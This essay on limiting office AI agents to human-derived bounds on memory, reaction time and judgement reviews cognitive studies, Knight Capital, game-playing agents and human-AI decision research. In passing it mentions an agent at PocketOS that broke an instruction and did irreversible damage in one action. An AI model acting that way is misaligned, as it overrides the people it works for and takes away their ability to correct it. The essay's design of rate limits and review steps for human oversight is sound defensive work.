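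These failures don't weaken the claim about memory, which has more support. Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, asked people to type a list of 48 words from eight categories, such as fruit. In two experiments with 40 people each, those who expected to have the list at the test remembered much less of it than those who knew they wouldn't. People remember less of the particular things they expect to find again, but this doesn't show that search engines weaken memory in general. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, a review that pools earlier studies, conclude that people who already know a lot are less susceptible to the effect.

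Sparrow's more comforting result, that people remember where things are, looks less secure. Magen and Tomer-Offen found that people who relied on the list also recalled fewer of its categories, the kind of thing people need to remember in order to search. In earlier experiments, people still remembered a list's theme, but those lists were short and had only one theme. In seven experiments with 892 people, reported in *Digital amnesia*, Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman (2026) found that taking a screenshot of a picture made people remember it less well and didn't improve their memory for its source.

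A person also has to realise that a search is worth making. In the experiments in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people saved the word pairs they found hardest and looked them up when they weren't confident of the answer. But confidence is an imperfect guide. In Ngai and Gilbert's first experiment, untrained people predicted before the main task that they would get 47% right from memory, but they got 65%. Too little confidence leads to some unnecessary searches, but too much is worse, because a clerk who is sure of a wrong postcode won't look it up.

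Suppose the clerk corrects a record for a Mrs Patel at 41 Mill Lane and, an hour later, one for a Mrs Patel at 14 Mill Lane. They may be the same customer. Searching for the surname would show both records in a second, but the clerk will search only if something about the second record brings the first to mind. Even with both on the screen, the clerk has to compare names, dates and phone numbers without mixing them up, and Oberauer's results suggest that this is where people make mistakes.

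### Is a notebook part of its owner's memory?

Notes have counted as tools so far, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some notes are literally part of a person's memory. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he takes everywhere. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what stored memory does for her. They argue that a process that would count as remembering if it happened entirely in the head should still count when part of it happens on paper.

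The argument covers only notes used the way Otto uses his notebook. He always has it with him, can find things in it easily, and believes what he reads in it without checking. Clark and Chalmers also suggest, less confidently, that he must have accepted each entry at some point. An ordinary search engine usually wouldn't meet these conditions, because people don't automatically believe the results.

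The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa give the main reply. They hold that being closely connected to a process doesn't make a thing part of it, and that Otto is simply a man using a notebook. They also point out that human memory has features that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

The experiments on offloading partly support each side. Dupre and Ball's students stopped rehearsing their task once they trusted the reminders, as one would expect if the reminders had taken over part of what memory does. But people also struggle when they lose a calculator they had counted on, and that hardly makes the calculator part of their minds. The notebook is also a poor substitute for memory when it comes to noticing connections, which matters for clerical work. If a friend mentions a restaurant on 53rd Street, Inga may suddenly think of the museum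 nearby, but Otto won't unless he happens to open the notebook.

Accepting Clark and Chalmers's argument would change who counts as an unaided human. A clerk's notebook would be part of the clerk's memory, so the reference human for an agent's memory would keep any personal notes in constant use. The customer database and the search engine would still be tools. Likewise, if an agent loads a file of its own notes at the start of every run and acts on them without checking, the file would be part of its memory, and a limit that covered only the model would miss it. An employer who rejects the argument can set the same limits by listing the notes among the tools, which is probably easier than settling the philosophical question.

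### What an agent has instead

A language model works from its context window, the text it can take into account when producing its next output. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a window of a million tokens in 2024, and other leading developers have since matched it. The clerk's 10,000 records, at 50 words each, come to about 670,000 tokens, so an agent could have all of them in its window at once, while the clerk can hold only about four chunks in mind.

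Unlike human working memory, a model's context window holds a large amount of text word for word until the run ends or the software removes it. The model may still overlook something in it, though. The questions in *NoLiMa*, a 2025 test, share no key words with the sentence containing the answer. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens. Newer models probably do better, but a large window doesn't guarantee that a model will notice what matters in it.

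Agents can also write notes to a file, search a database and copy the results into their context window. They do nothing between runs, so their prospective memory (remembering to do something later) depends mostly on scheduling software that starts them at a set time.

| | Unaided person | Person with notes, reminders and search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding in mind | About four chunks | About four chunks, with the rest on paper or a screen | Up to about a million tokens in view |
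| Storing for the long term | A great deal, but patchy and fading | Whatever someone wrote down and kept | Stored files, and what the model learned in training |
| Acting at the right time | 37% on time in the email experiment | 84% with a reminder, 92% with a scheduled email | As reliable as the schedule |
| Noticing a link nobody searched for | Sometimes | Sometimes, but perhaps less often for saved material | Possible for anything in the window |

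The largest difference from a tool-assisted human is in the last row. An agent with both Mrs Patels' records in its context window can connect them without thinking to search. If it can only fetch one record at a time, it has much the same limit as the clerk.

### Which memory limits make sense

Limiting an agent to four items in memory would be pointless, because it could not read its instructions. General caps on storage, which some researchers have proposed for AI, do little to limit what the agent does with the information. A small context window can also make an agent less safe, because many agents replace older text with a summary when the window fills up, and the summary may leave out an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything".

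It makes more sense to limit what an agent may retain. The employer could let it keep a general lesson, such as that "St" before a place name often means "Saint", but no customer's details. To check the changes, the clerk still needs a full record of them, which the employer can store where the agent has no access.

The employer should also limit how long the agent keeps information, because ordinary forgetting gives customers some protection. The students in Grinschgl and colleagues' study had handled every object themselves, yet within the hour many could place only about half of them. A clerk will have forgotten most of the 10,000 addresses by the following week, but they stay in a file until someone deletes it. Human forgetting is too uneven to set an exact time limit, so the employer should base the limit on the work, for example by deleting the agent's working notes once the clerk has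 checked that day's corrections. Scheduled actions also need an end date, or the agent may carry out a request that everyone else has forgotten.

The most important memory limit is probably on which records an agent may combine. Each record may be harmless by itself, but a change of address, a new surname and a cancelled joint account together suggest a divorce. A clerk reading the records one at a time would rarely make the connection. In 1989 the United States Supreme Court recognised a similar protection when it ruled that the FBI could withhold a person's compiled criminal record. Much of the information was already public but scattered across courthouses and police stations, and the court held that people had a privacy interest in this "practical obscurity". An agent with every record in its context window removes that obscurity without anyone having decided that it should.

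Telling an agent not to combine records is weak protection once it can see them all. It is safer to give the agent one record at a time, clear its context window between records, and restrict its searches so that it can't reassemble the collection. The agent would then miss the two Mrs Patels. To catch cases like that, the employer could have a separate program compare names and addresses and send likely duplicates to the clerk.

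## Reaction time, with and without automatic triggers

If an agent starts merging the records of customers who merely share a surname, how many it spoils depends on how soon someone stops it, which depends partly on the overseer's reaction time. Reaction time is easy to confuse with throughput, but a person or program can react quickly and process work slowly, or the reverse.

One example is Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Sony built to race cars in a PlayStation game. According to *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), the program acted only 10 times a second, while the human drivers' wheels and pedals passed on 60 adjustments a second. But it responded to what it observed in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. An early draft of the paper implied that the program's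 lower rate of action made the contest fair. A referee objected, in Nature's *Peer Review File*, that "frequency in decisions is not the same as latency" (reaction time).

People can make the same mistake with an office agent. A purchasing agent limited to one order an hour can still buy the last discounted flight before anyone sees the price change.

### Reflexes and choices

The simplest test of reaction time has one signal and one response. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults in New Zealand to press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays in the screen and the mouse. Age made little difference. Before that correction, people aged 18 to 24 averaged 218 milliseconds and people aged 59 to 65 averaged 239.

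Other recent large studies put the average between 233 and nearly 400 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues suspect that slow equipment explains much of the spread, since computers can add as much as 100 milliseconds to the measured time. Anyone who bases a limit on a human reaction time should therefore check how the researchers measured it.

People can respond this fast because they have nothing to decide. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick measured how much longer they take when they have to choose. If there are *n* equally likely signals, and each calls for a different response, Hick's law gives the average time as:

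T = b × log₂(n + 1)

The constant *b* depends on the person and the task. The "+ 1" is there because the person also has to decide whether a signal has appeared. With one signal, log₂(2) is 1, so *b* is the time the person takes when there is no choice to make.

*Game Player Response Times versus Task Dexterity and Decision Complexity* (Jiang, Kundu and Claypool, 2020) reports an experiment in which 66 people pressed a key when a box on a screen changed colour. There were one, two or three possible colours, each with its own key. Responses took about 50% longer with two colours than with one, and about twice as long with three. This is close to Hick's law, which predicts 58% longer and exactly twice as long.

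With one colour, people in these tests took roughly 330 milliseconds, perhaps partly because they used their own computers. Taking that as *b*, the law gives:

- two choices: 330 × log₂(3) ≈ 520 milliseconds
- three choices: 330 × log₂(4) = 660 milliseconds
- seven choices: 330 × log₂(8) = 990 milliseconds

Practice can make the increase much smaller. But the law applies only when people already know the options and which response goes with each signal. Working out what is going on takes longer. The disoriented pilots whom Fitts and colleagues described took 1.55 seconds just to begin moving the controls, although they had practised levelling an aircraft many times.

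### Deciding in advance

An automatic trigger is a program that carries out a set response when a set condition occurs. For example, an investor who owns shares worth $100 each might tell a broker to sell them if the price falls to $90. The investor can spend an evening on that decision. If the price reaches $90 a month later, the broker's computer sells within milliseconds because the investor has already decided.

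The investor reacts no faster than before, and can't reconsider before the computer sells. If the price fell only because another trader mistyped an order, the computer sells anyway, and the price may recover a minute later. The students' scheduled emails had the same weakness.

An agent could check the news before deciding whether to sell and still finish within seconds. Because it would be making a new decision, it would be a mistake to set its reaction time limit to match an automatic trigger's, just as it would be to set its speed limit to match a script's.

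Triggers that stop something are usually safer than triggers that start something, because people can think afterwards and restart it. Stopping can also do harm, for instance by leaving a payment half made, but people can often foresee those cases.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, sent orders automatically but relied on its staff to stop them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what happened on August 1, 2012.

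In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held old code for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones. Because of a change Knight had made in 2005, the code no longer detected when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending smaller orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of orders and over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

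Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and people generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms and didn't display the account's limit, and its figures were inaccurate when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction in the same way.

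Faster reactions would not have helped, because people noticed something odd early on but didn't understand it, and one of their attempted fixes made things worse.

An automatic stop could have worked without anyone understanding the fault. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. At the average rate these positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight would have had to connect the limit beforehand and accept that it might sometimes halt legitimate trading.

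### Game-playing agents with human delays

Researchers have often slowed down their game-playing agents, because a win that comes from superhuman reflexes is weak evidence of good strategy. The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which played a fast fighting game, reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with over 200 for people, and this was the main criticism of them. Agents trained with delays of two or four game frames were still fairly strong, but performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames, or 100 to 167 milliseconds.

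*At Human Speed* (2018) found the same kind of drop when the researchers added a fixed delay between an agent choosing an action and the action reaching the game. They then gave the agents a design that predicts ahead to make up for the delay, and these agents could challenge world-class players at a human-like reaction time.

OpenAI Five, which played the team game *Dota 2*, had a reaction time of 167 to 267 milliseconds and acted 7.5 times a second. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that it beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019, then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or about 99% excluding games its opponents abandoned. But at every step it received all the information available to its team, while a human player has to click around the map to find it.

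Wurman and colleagues tested the effect of delay directly by retraining Gran Turismo Sophy with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds on the track where its lead over people was smallest. All three versions still achieved superhuman lap times, but they drove these laps alone, and the delayed versions never raced against people. In the correspondence that Nature published, Wurman and colleagues argue that reaction time matters less in racing than in games that depend on quick reflexes.

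That seems right, probably because a racetrack is predictable. The agent had a map of roughly the next six seconds of road, so it could prepare for a bend well in advance. In a fighting game, the opponent's next move is much harder to predict. A delay mainly limits how an agent responds to things it didn't expect, and has little effect when the agent can plan ahead. Customer records are even more predictable than a racetrack, because they don't change while the agent is reading them.

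### A delay that varies

These experiments gave agents a fixed delay or one within a narrow range, but human reaction times vary more. In the study by Woods and colleagues, a participant's reaction times typically had a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds across trials. The variation is skewed toward slow responses, because nobody can respond much faster than usual, while a moment's distraction can make someone much slower.

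Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, built this unevenness into simulated partners, which they use to train agents to cooperate with people. The task is a game in which two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. Each simulated partner has its own average delays, within these ranges:

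- 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it observes
- 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key
- 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can begin another action

The delays vary around these averages. The program draws each one from an ex-Gaussian distribution, which adds a random number from a bell curve to one from an exponential distribution. The exponential number is usually small but occasionally large, which produces the long tail of slow responses.

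The partners have other human limits. They can't detect small changes in speed or tilt, and each key press has to last at least 80 milliseconds, which limits how often they can act.

The tail of the reaction-time distribution matters as well as the average. In a simplified example, one agent always responds in exactly 200 milliseconds, and another takes 170 milliseconds plus a random, exponentially distributed delay averaging 30, so both average 200. If a response is useless after 250 milliseconds, the first agent is never late, but the second is late whenever its random delay exceeds 80 milliseconds, about 7% of the time (e^(−80/30) ≈ 0.07). A colleague who had practised only with the first agent would be unprepared for those late responses. A fixed delay is also easier for an agent to work around, because it can learn to start every action exactly 200 milliseconds early.

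Simmons and colleagues compared the simulated partners with 20 people playing alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, constrained agents 1.62 times and unconstrained agents 6.12 times. The constrained agents were closer to people than the unconstrained agents were on 15 of 22 measures, but not on how quickly they corrected a tilt. People took 286 milliseconds, unconstrained agents 146 and constrained agents 131. The constrained agents' time was shorter than their own combined delay of 140 to 190 milliseconds, probably because they had learned to predict the tilt, so a realistic delay doesn't guarantee realistic reactions.

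It is too early to know whether training with these partners helps an agent work with real people. As of October 2026, Simmons and colleagues had planned a study with 100 participants but not yet run it.

A fixed minimum delay may still be the better limit for an office agent. A single response that comes too soon shows a breach, whereas checking whether varying delays follow the right distribution takes many responses. Varying delays are more useful for simulating a person.

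### Acting at human speed and stepping in

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, and the best human team at *League of Legends*, another team game. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with vision no better than 20/20, and would react and click no faster than a professional player. These conditions limit perception, reaction time and throughput separately, and the camera would remove the kind of advantage that OpenAI Five had.

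The champion team T1 accepted. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports that T1's best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said on Korean television that equal reaction speeds would let judgement and positioning decide the result. Nobody had confirmed a date by April 2026, and it is unclear whether the match took place.

Conditions like these match an agent to a person doing the same task. They make sense wherever agents compete with people, as in an online auction or a queue for clinic appointments. A delay of 250 milliseconds is about right if the person only has to press a button. If the person has to choose between three options, Hick's law suggests a delay closer to 660 milliseconds.

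A human overseer who may need to stop the agent has a harder task, because they have to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide what to do. An agent that waits 250 milliseconds before each action and does one thing at a time can complete up to four actions a second.

| What the person has to do | Time needed | Actions the agent completes meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button at an expected signal | 0.23 seconds | 0 |
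| Choose between three known responses | 0.66 seconds | 2 |
| Take in an instrument panel and begin to respond | 1.55 seconds | 6 |
| Read one customer record of 50 words | 13 seconds | 52 |
| Find and stop a fault like Knight's | 45 minutes | 10,800 |

At four actions a second, the agent would change all 10,000 customer records in under 42 minutes, which is less time than Knight took to stop its orders. If the agent can work on many records at once, the quarter-second delay may not reduce its throughput at all. Knight would have lost about as much if each of its 4 million trades had happened a quarter of a second later.

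Giving an overseer time to step in therefore requires a limit based on the overseer's own response time:

maximum rate = errors the employer can tolerate / time from first error to stop

Knight's 45 minutes came from a single incident at one firm, so an employer should measure its own figure. It could plant a harmless error without telling the clerk and time how long the agent keeps running. If the clerk takes 10 minutes to stop it, and the employer is willing to repair 50 records, the agent may change five records a minute. The job then takes about 33 hours, compared with 167 by hand.

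An automatic stop can shorten the response time and so allow a higher rate, but only for faults that someone anticipated. No rate limit helps when a single action does all the damage, as it did at PocketOS. Such actions need a waiting period long enough for someone to review them.

An employer that delays the agent's other actions should still let it stop immediately. When the clerk tells the agent to halt, a human-like pause only lets more errors through. Simmons and colleagues make a similar exception in their game, where a partner incurs a new set of delays when it presses a key but not when it releases one.

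## Judgement, with and without decision aids

A clerk who has time to stop an agent still needs judgement to decide whether to stop it. Tools seem to help less with judgement than with the other abilities. A script that changes "St" to "Street" carries out a decision the clerk has already made. A search can bring up two records for Mrs Patel, but the clerk still has to decide whether they belong to the same person.

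Scripts and search leave human judgement roughly as it was, but some other tools change it. Psychologists had evidence of such changes before most offices had computers.

### Formulas against experts

Suppose the clerk wants a formula for spotting duplicate customers. A pair of records gets 2 points for the same surname, 4 for the same phone number and 5 for the same date of birth, and the office merges any pair that scores 8 or more. The clerk can choose the points by looking at past pairs already known to be the same customer or different ones. If the two Mrs Patels share a surname and a phone number but not a date of birth, their records score 6 and stay separate.

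In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed twenty studies that compared statistical methods with skilled people at predicting, for example, how well students would do or who would violate parole. The statistical methods consistently did better, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, and clinical psychologists reacted with hostility and disbelief.

Later reviews mostly agreed with Meehl. Grove and colleagues pooled studies from psychology, medicine, forensics and finance, and found that statistical methods had an average advantage of 0.12 standard deviations. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes this advantage as small but consistent. In many individual studies, it would mean that the two methods performed about equally well. Statistical methods probably do better partly because a formula gives the same fact the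 same weight every time, whereas a tired person's weighting varies.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* notes, however, that simple rules of thumb, which some researchers propose as models of how people judge, have occasionally been more accurate than statistical models. It also warns that averages across finance, medicine and education are hard to apply to a particular clinic.

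But prediction is only part of judgement. Meehl himself gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict he will go this week too, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg would predict otherwise. The equivalent in the clerk's office might be twins who share a surname, a phone number and a date of birth, and so score 11.

A formula is also a rule fixed in advance, so it reduces the number of cases that need judgement, but applying it is not judgement. Someone still has to choose which facts count, notice when a case doesn't fit, and decide whether to merge records at 7 points or at 8. That threshold depends on how much worse it is to merge two different people's records than to leave a duplicate. Several researchers have proposed dividing the work this way, with people choosing the facts and a formula combining them.

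### Radiologists with AI

Modern decision aids can do more than add up points. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and helped them detect cancers.

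Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it. The remaining cancers were found between screening rounds. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also reduced scan reading by 44% (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

This is strong evidence that a tool can improve expert decisions, but how it does so is less clear. The AI assigned two readers to the riskier scans and one to the rest, so part of the gain may come from directing radiologists' attention better, without improving their judgement of each scan. The trial also had no group in which the AI read scans alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

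The figures also show that finding more cancers differs from making better decisions about them. They imply that screening with AI detected about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. But cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 per 1,000 to 1.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers therefore probably wouldn't have appeared within two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may still have helped the women, but someone has to decide how to treat each cancer, and they can't do that from the detection rate.

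### When people do worse than the AI alone

Even when an AI system improves a person's decisions, the two together usually don't beat the better of them working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

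The average combines kinds of experiment that had very different results. In this table, a positive number means that people with AI did better than both people alone and AI alone.

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
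| AI better than people | −0.54 |

In nearly all of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final choice. Two of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

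*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that most of those experiments involved older systems that sort things into categories. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35.

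The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few researchers had tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and extracting, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. But the agreement with the 2024 review, which drew on an almost entirely different set of studies, makes a large error less likely.

Trials with doctors support the same conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the other two, from 2025 and 2026, AI helped the doctors, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

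Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, since the experiments' designs weren't randomly assigned, but it fits the older proposal that people choose the facts and a formula combine them. Feedback may help too. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* found no overall benefit from AI explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same studies by other researchers, found that explanations were associated with better joint results where people also learned whether they had been right, and with worse results where they didn't.

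### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error it leads to: following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about.

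*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured how often doctors follow wrong advice. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology were each given 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical sources, and judged whether each source supported that answer. Finally, they could keep their own answer or change it.

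Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues report enough counts to work out what happened in all 736 decisions.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | | 736 | 608 |

In the 48 decisions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians gave up the right answer 17 times. Those who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. So physicians were checking CORA's answers against the sources rather than simply deferring to it, but this check sometimes led them to the wrong answer.

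CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. Automation bias cannot explain that gap, because a person who always accepts the AI's answer does as well as the AI. The physicians did worse because they ended up with a wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right, and correctly overruled it only 31 times. The harm from automation bias is that it makes the person less useful as a check on the AI.

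The effect can be much stronger than this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Experience helped, but not enough to be a reliable safeguard. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

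Training doesn't seem to be enough either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented cases, with the option of using ChatGPT. Physicians given a version with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given one without.

An AI's predictions may rarely make people less accurate because the AI is rarely wrong, so a low rate of such losses is weak evidence of how well people would catch its mistakes. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction in only 0.6% of 5,264 observations. But the prediction was wrong in just 120 of them, and in 12 of those 120 the pathologist adopted the error and became less accurate.

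Better tools could even make the checking worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters using a high-quality AI were less careful in reading résumés, and made worse choices, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

### When the permitted tools include an AI model

All this makes it hard to say what a tool-assisted human's judgement is, and it gets harder as AI models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, has compared recent models with skilled people on the same tasks. The models usually match or beat the people on coding and optimisation, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In METR's original tests, the length of task that the best models could complete, measured by how long people needed for it, doubled every four months, according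 to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

Models look weaker on work that is harder to score. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its own researchers considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

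Abilities also vary within a single job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a new model's training, but only 25% of those that involve writing the software that runs finished models. Fitts and colleagues thought people were bad at monitoring, so an agent may be better than a person at watching for trouble and worse at deciding what to build.

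Suppose an employer rules that an agent may do only what a clerk with ordinary office tools could do. If those tools include the model that the agent runs on, the rule is circular, because it limits the agent to what the agent can already do. The clerk could hand the model the whole job and accept whatever comes back, and so could change as many records as the agent, just as quickly, and draw on just as much information.

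Even if the permitted model differs from the agent's, the limit will move whenever the permitted model changes. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making AI training software run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. An employer who had limited an agent to the speed of "a person using the latest Claude model" would have raised the limit 1.8-fold without deciding to.

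Measuring real clerks wouldn't solve the problem. They sometimes reject a model's output, and like the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, they may do worse than the model would alone. An agent held to their standard would have to reproduce the mistakes they make when they wrongly overrule the model.

The simplest solution is to exclude any tool that makes decisions its user has not specified. This would rule out a language model that chooses corrections, but allow a spreadsheet, a script, a search of the database and the points formula for duplicates, because someone can read the rule each of these follows. Some tools are hard to classify, such as the many search engines that now write answers as well as find pages, so the employer should name the programs and versions it permits.

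### A requirement instead of a maximum

If the tools exclude AI, we can get usable human figures for speed, parallel work, memory and reaction time, and each can serve as a maximum for an agent. An agent that changes five records a minute instead of 3,000 gives the clerk time to notice a mistake. An agent that can't combine customers' records protects their privacy. In both cases, the employer gives up some performance and somebody benefits.

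A maximum on the quality of judgement has no such benefit. If clerks choose the wrong correction for 3% of records, an agent held to their level would have to get 300 of the 10,000 records wrong. That would leave 300 customers with bad addresses without making the agent easier to follow or stop. Some researchers have proposed building human biases into AI to make it safer, but worse decisions by an office agent would probably benefit no one.

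The human figure is more useful as a minimum. Before letting the agent correct addresses without review, the employer could have two experienced clerks and the agent correct the same 500 records separately. If the clerks agree with each other on 94% and the agent agrees with each of them about as often, there is little reason to think its judgement is worse than theirs. If it agrees with them on only 80%, someone should review the disagreements before the agent corrects any more records. The agent may be right in some of them.

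If some actions still need a person's judgement, a limit has to state which ones, who must judge them and how much time that person gets. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly proposes that, for joint work in science, people decide beforehand when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically, when a person must review it, and when the person and the AI should each reach a view before seeing the other's.

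The best candidates are actions that are hard to undo, and those where a person knows or can find out something the agent can't. Merging two customers' records meets both criteria, because separating their orders and payments afterwards may be impossible, and the clerk can phone Mrs Patel to check. Correcting "Steet" to "Street" is a poor candidate because it is easy to undo and needs no information the agent lacks.

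Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the person judging an agent's proposals should be better than the agent at that kind of decision, which seniority doesn't guarantee. It probably also helps if the person looks at the case before seeing the agent's proposal, as Chanda and colleagues' physicians did, because someone who has already reached a view will at least notice a disagreement. The evidence on the order is thin. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

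People are more likely to approve without looking if a limit requires their approval but doesn't set aside time for it, as may have happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an AI. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 assessments, with or without time pressure, but the experts' estimates seemed to be further off under pressure. The numbers are too small to show how much time is enough. The employer can get a better figure by timing clerks who make the same decision without the agent.

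For the agent that corrects customer records, the rule might be: "An experienced clerk decides on every merge before seeing the agent's proposal, and spends at least two minutes on each." If 150 of the 10,000 records lead to a proposed merge, this takes the clerk at least five hours. The database should reject any merge that lacks the clerk's decision, because the agent can easily break an instruction, as PocketOS found. Planting a few cases with known answers would show whether the clerk is still paying attention. Telling the clerk the results would also be useful, because such feedback seems to help people judge AI advice.

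### If the human judge is worse than the agent

The best objection to this kind of rule is that it can make decisions worse. In the 2024 review, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation where the AI was better than people. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, while the physicians who used it were right 82.6% of the time. As models improve, the objection will apply to more kinds of decision, and employers who insist on human judgement may cause avoidable errors.

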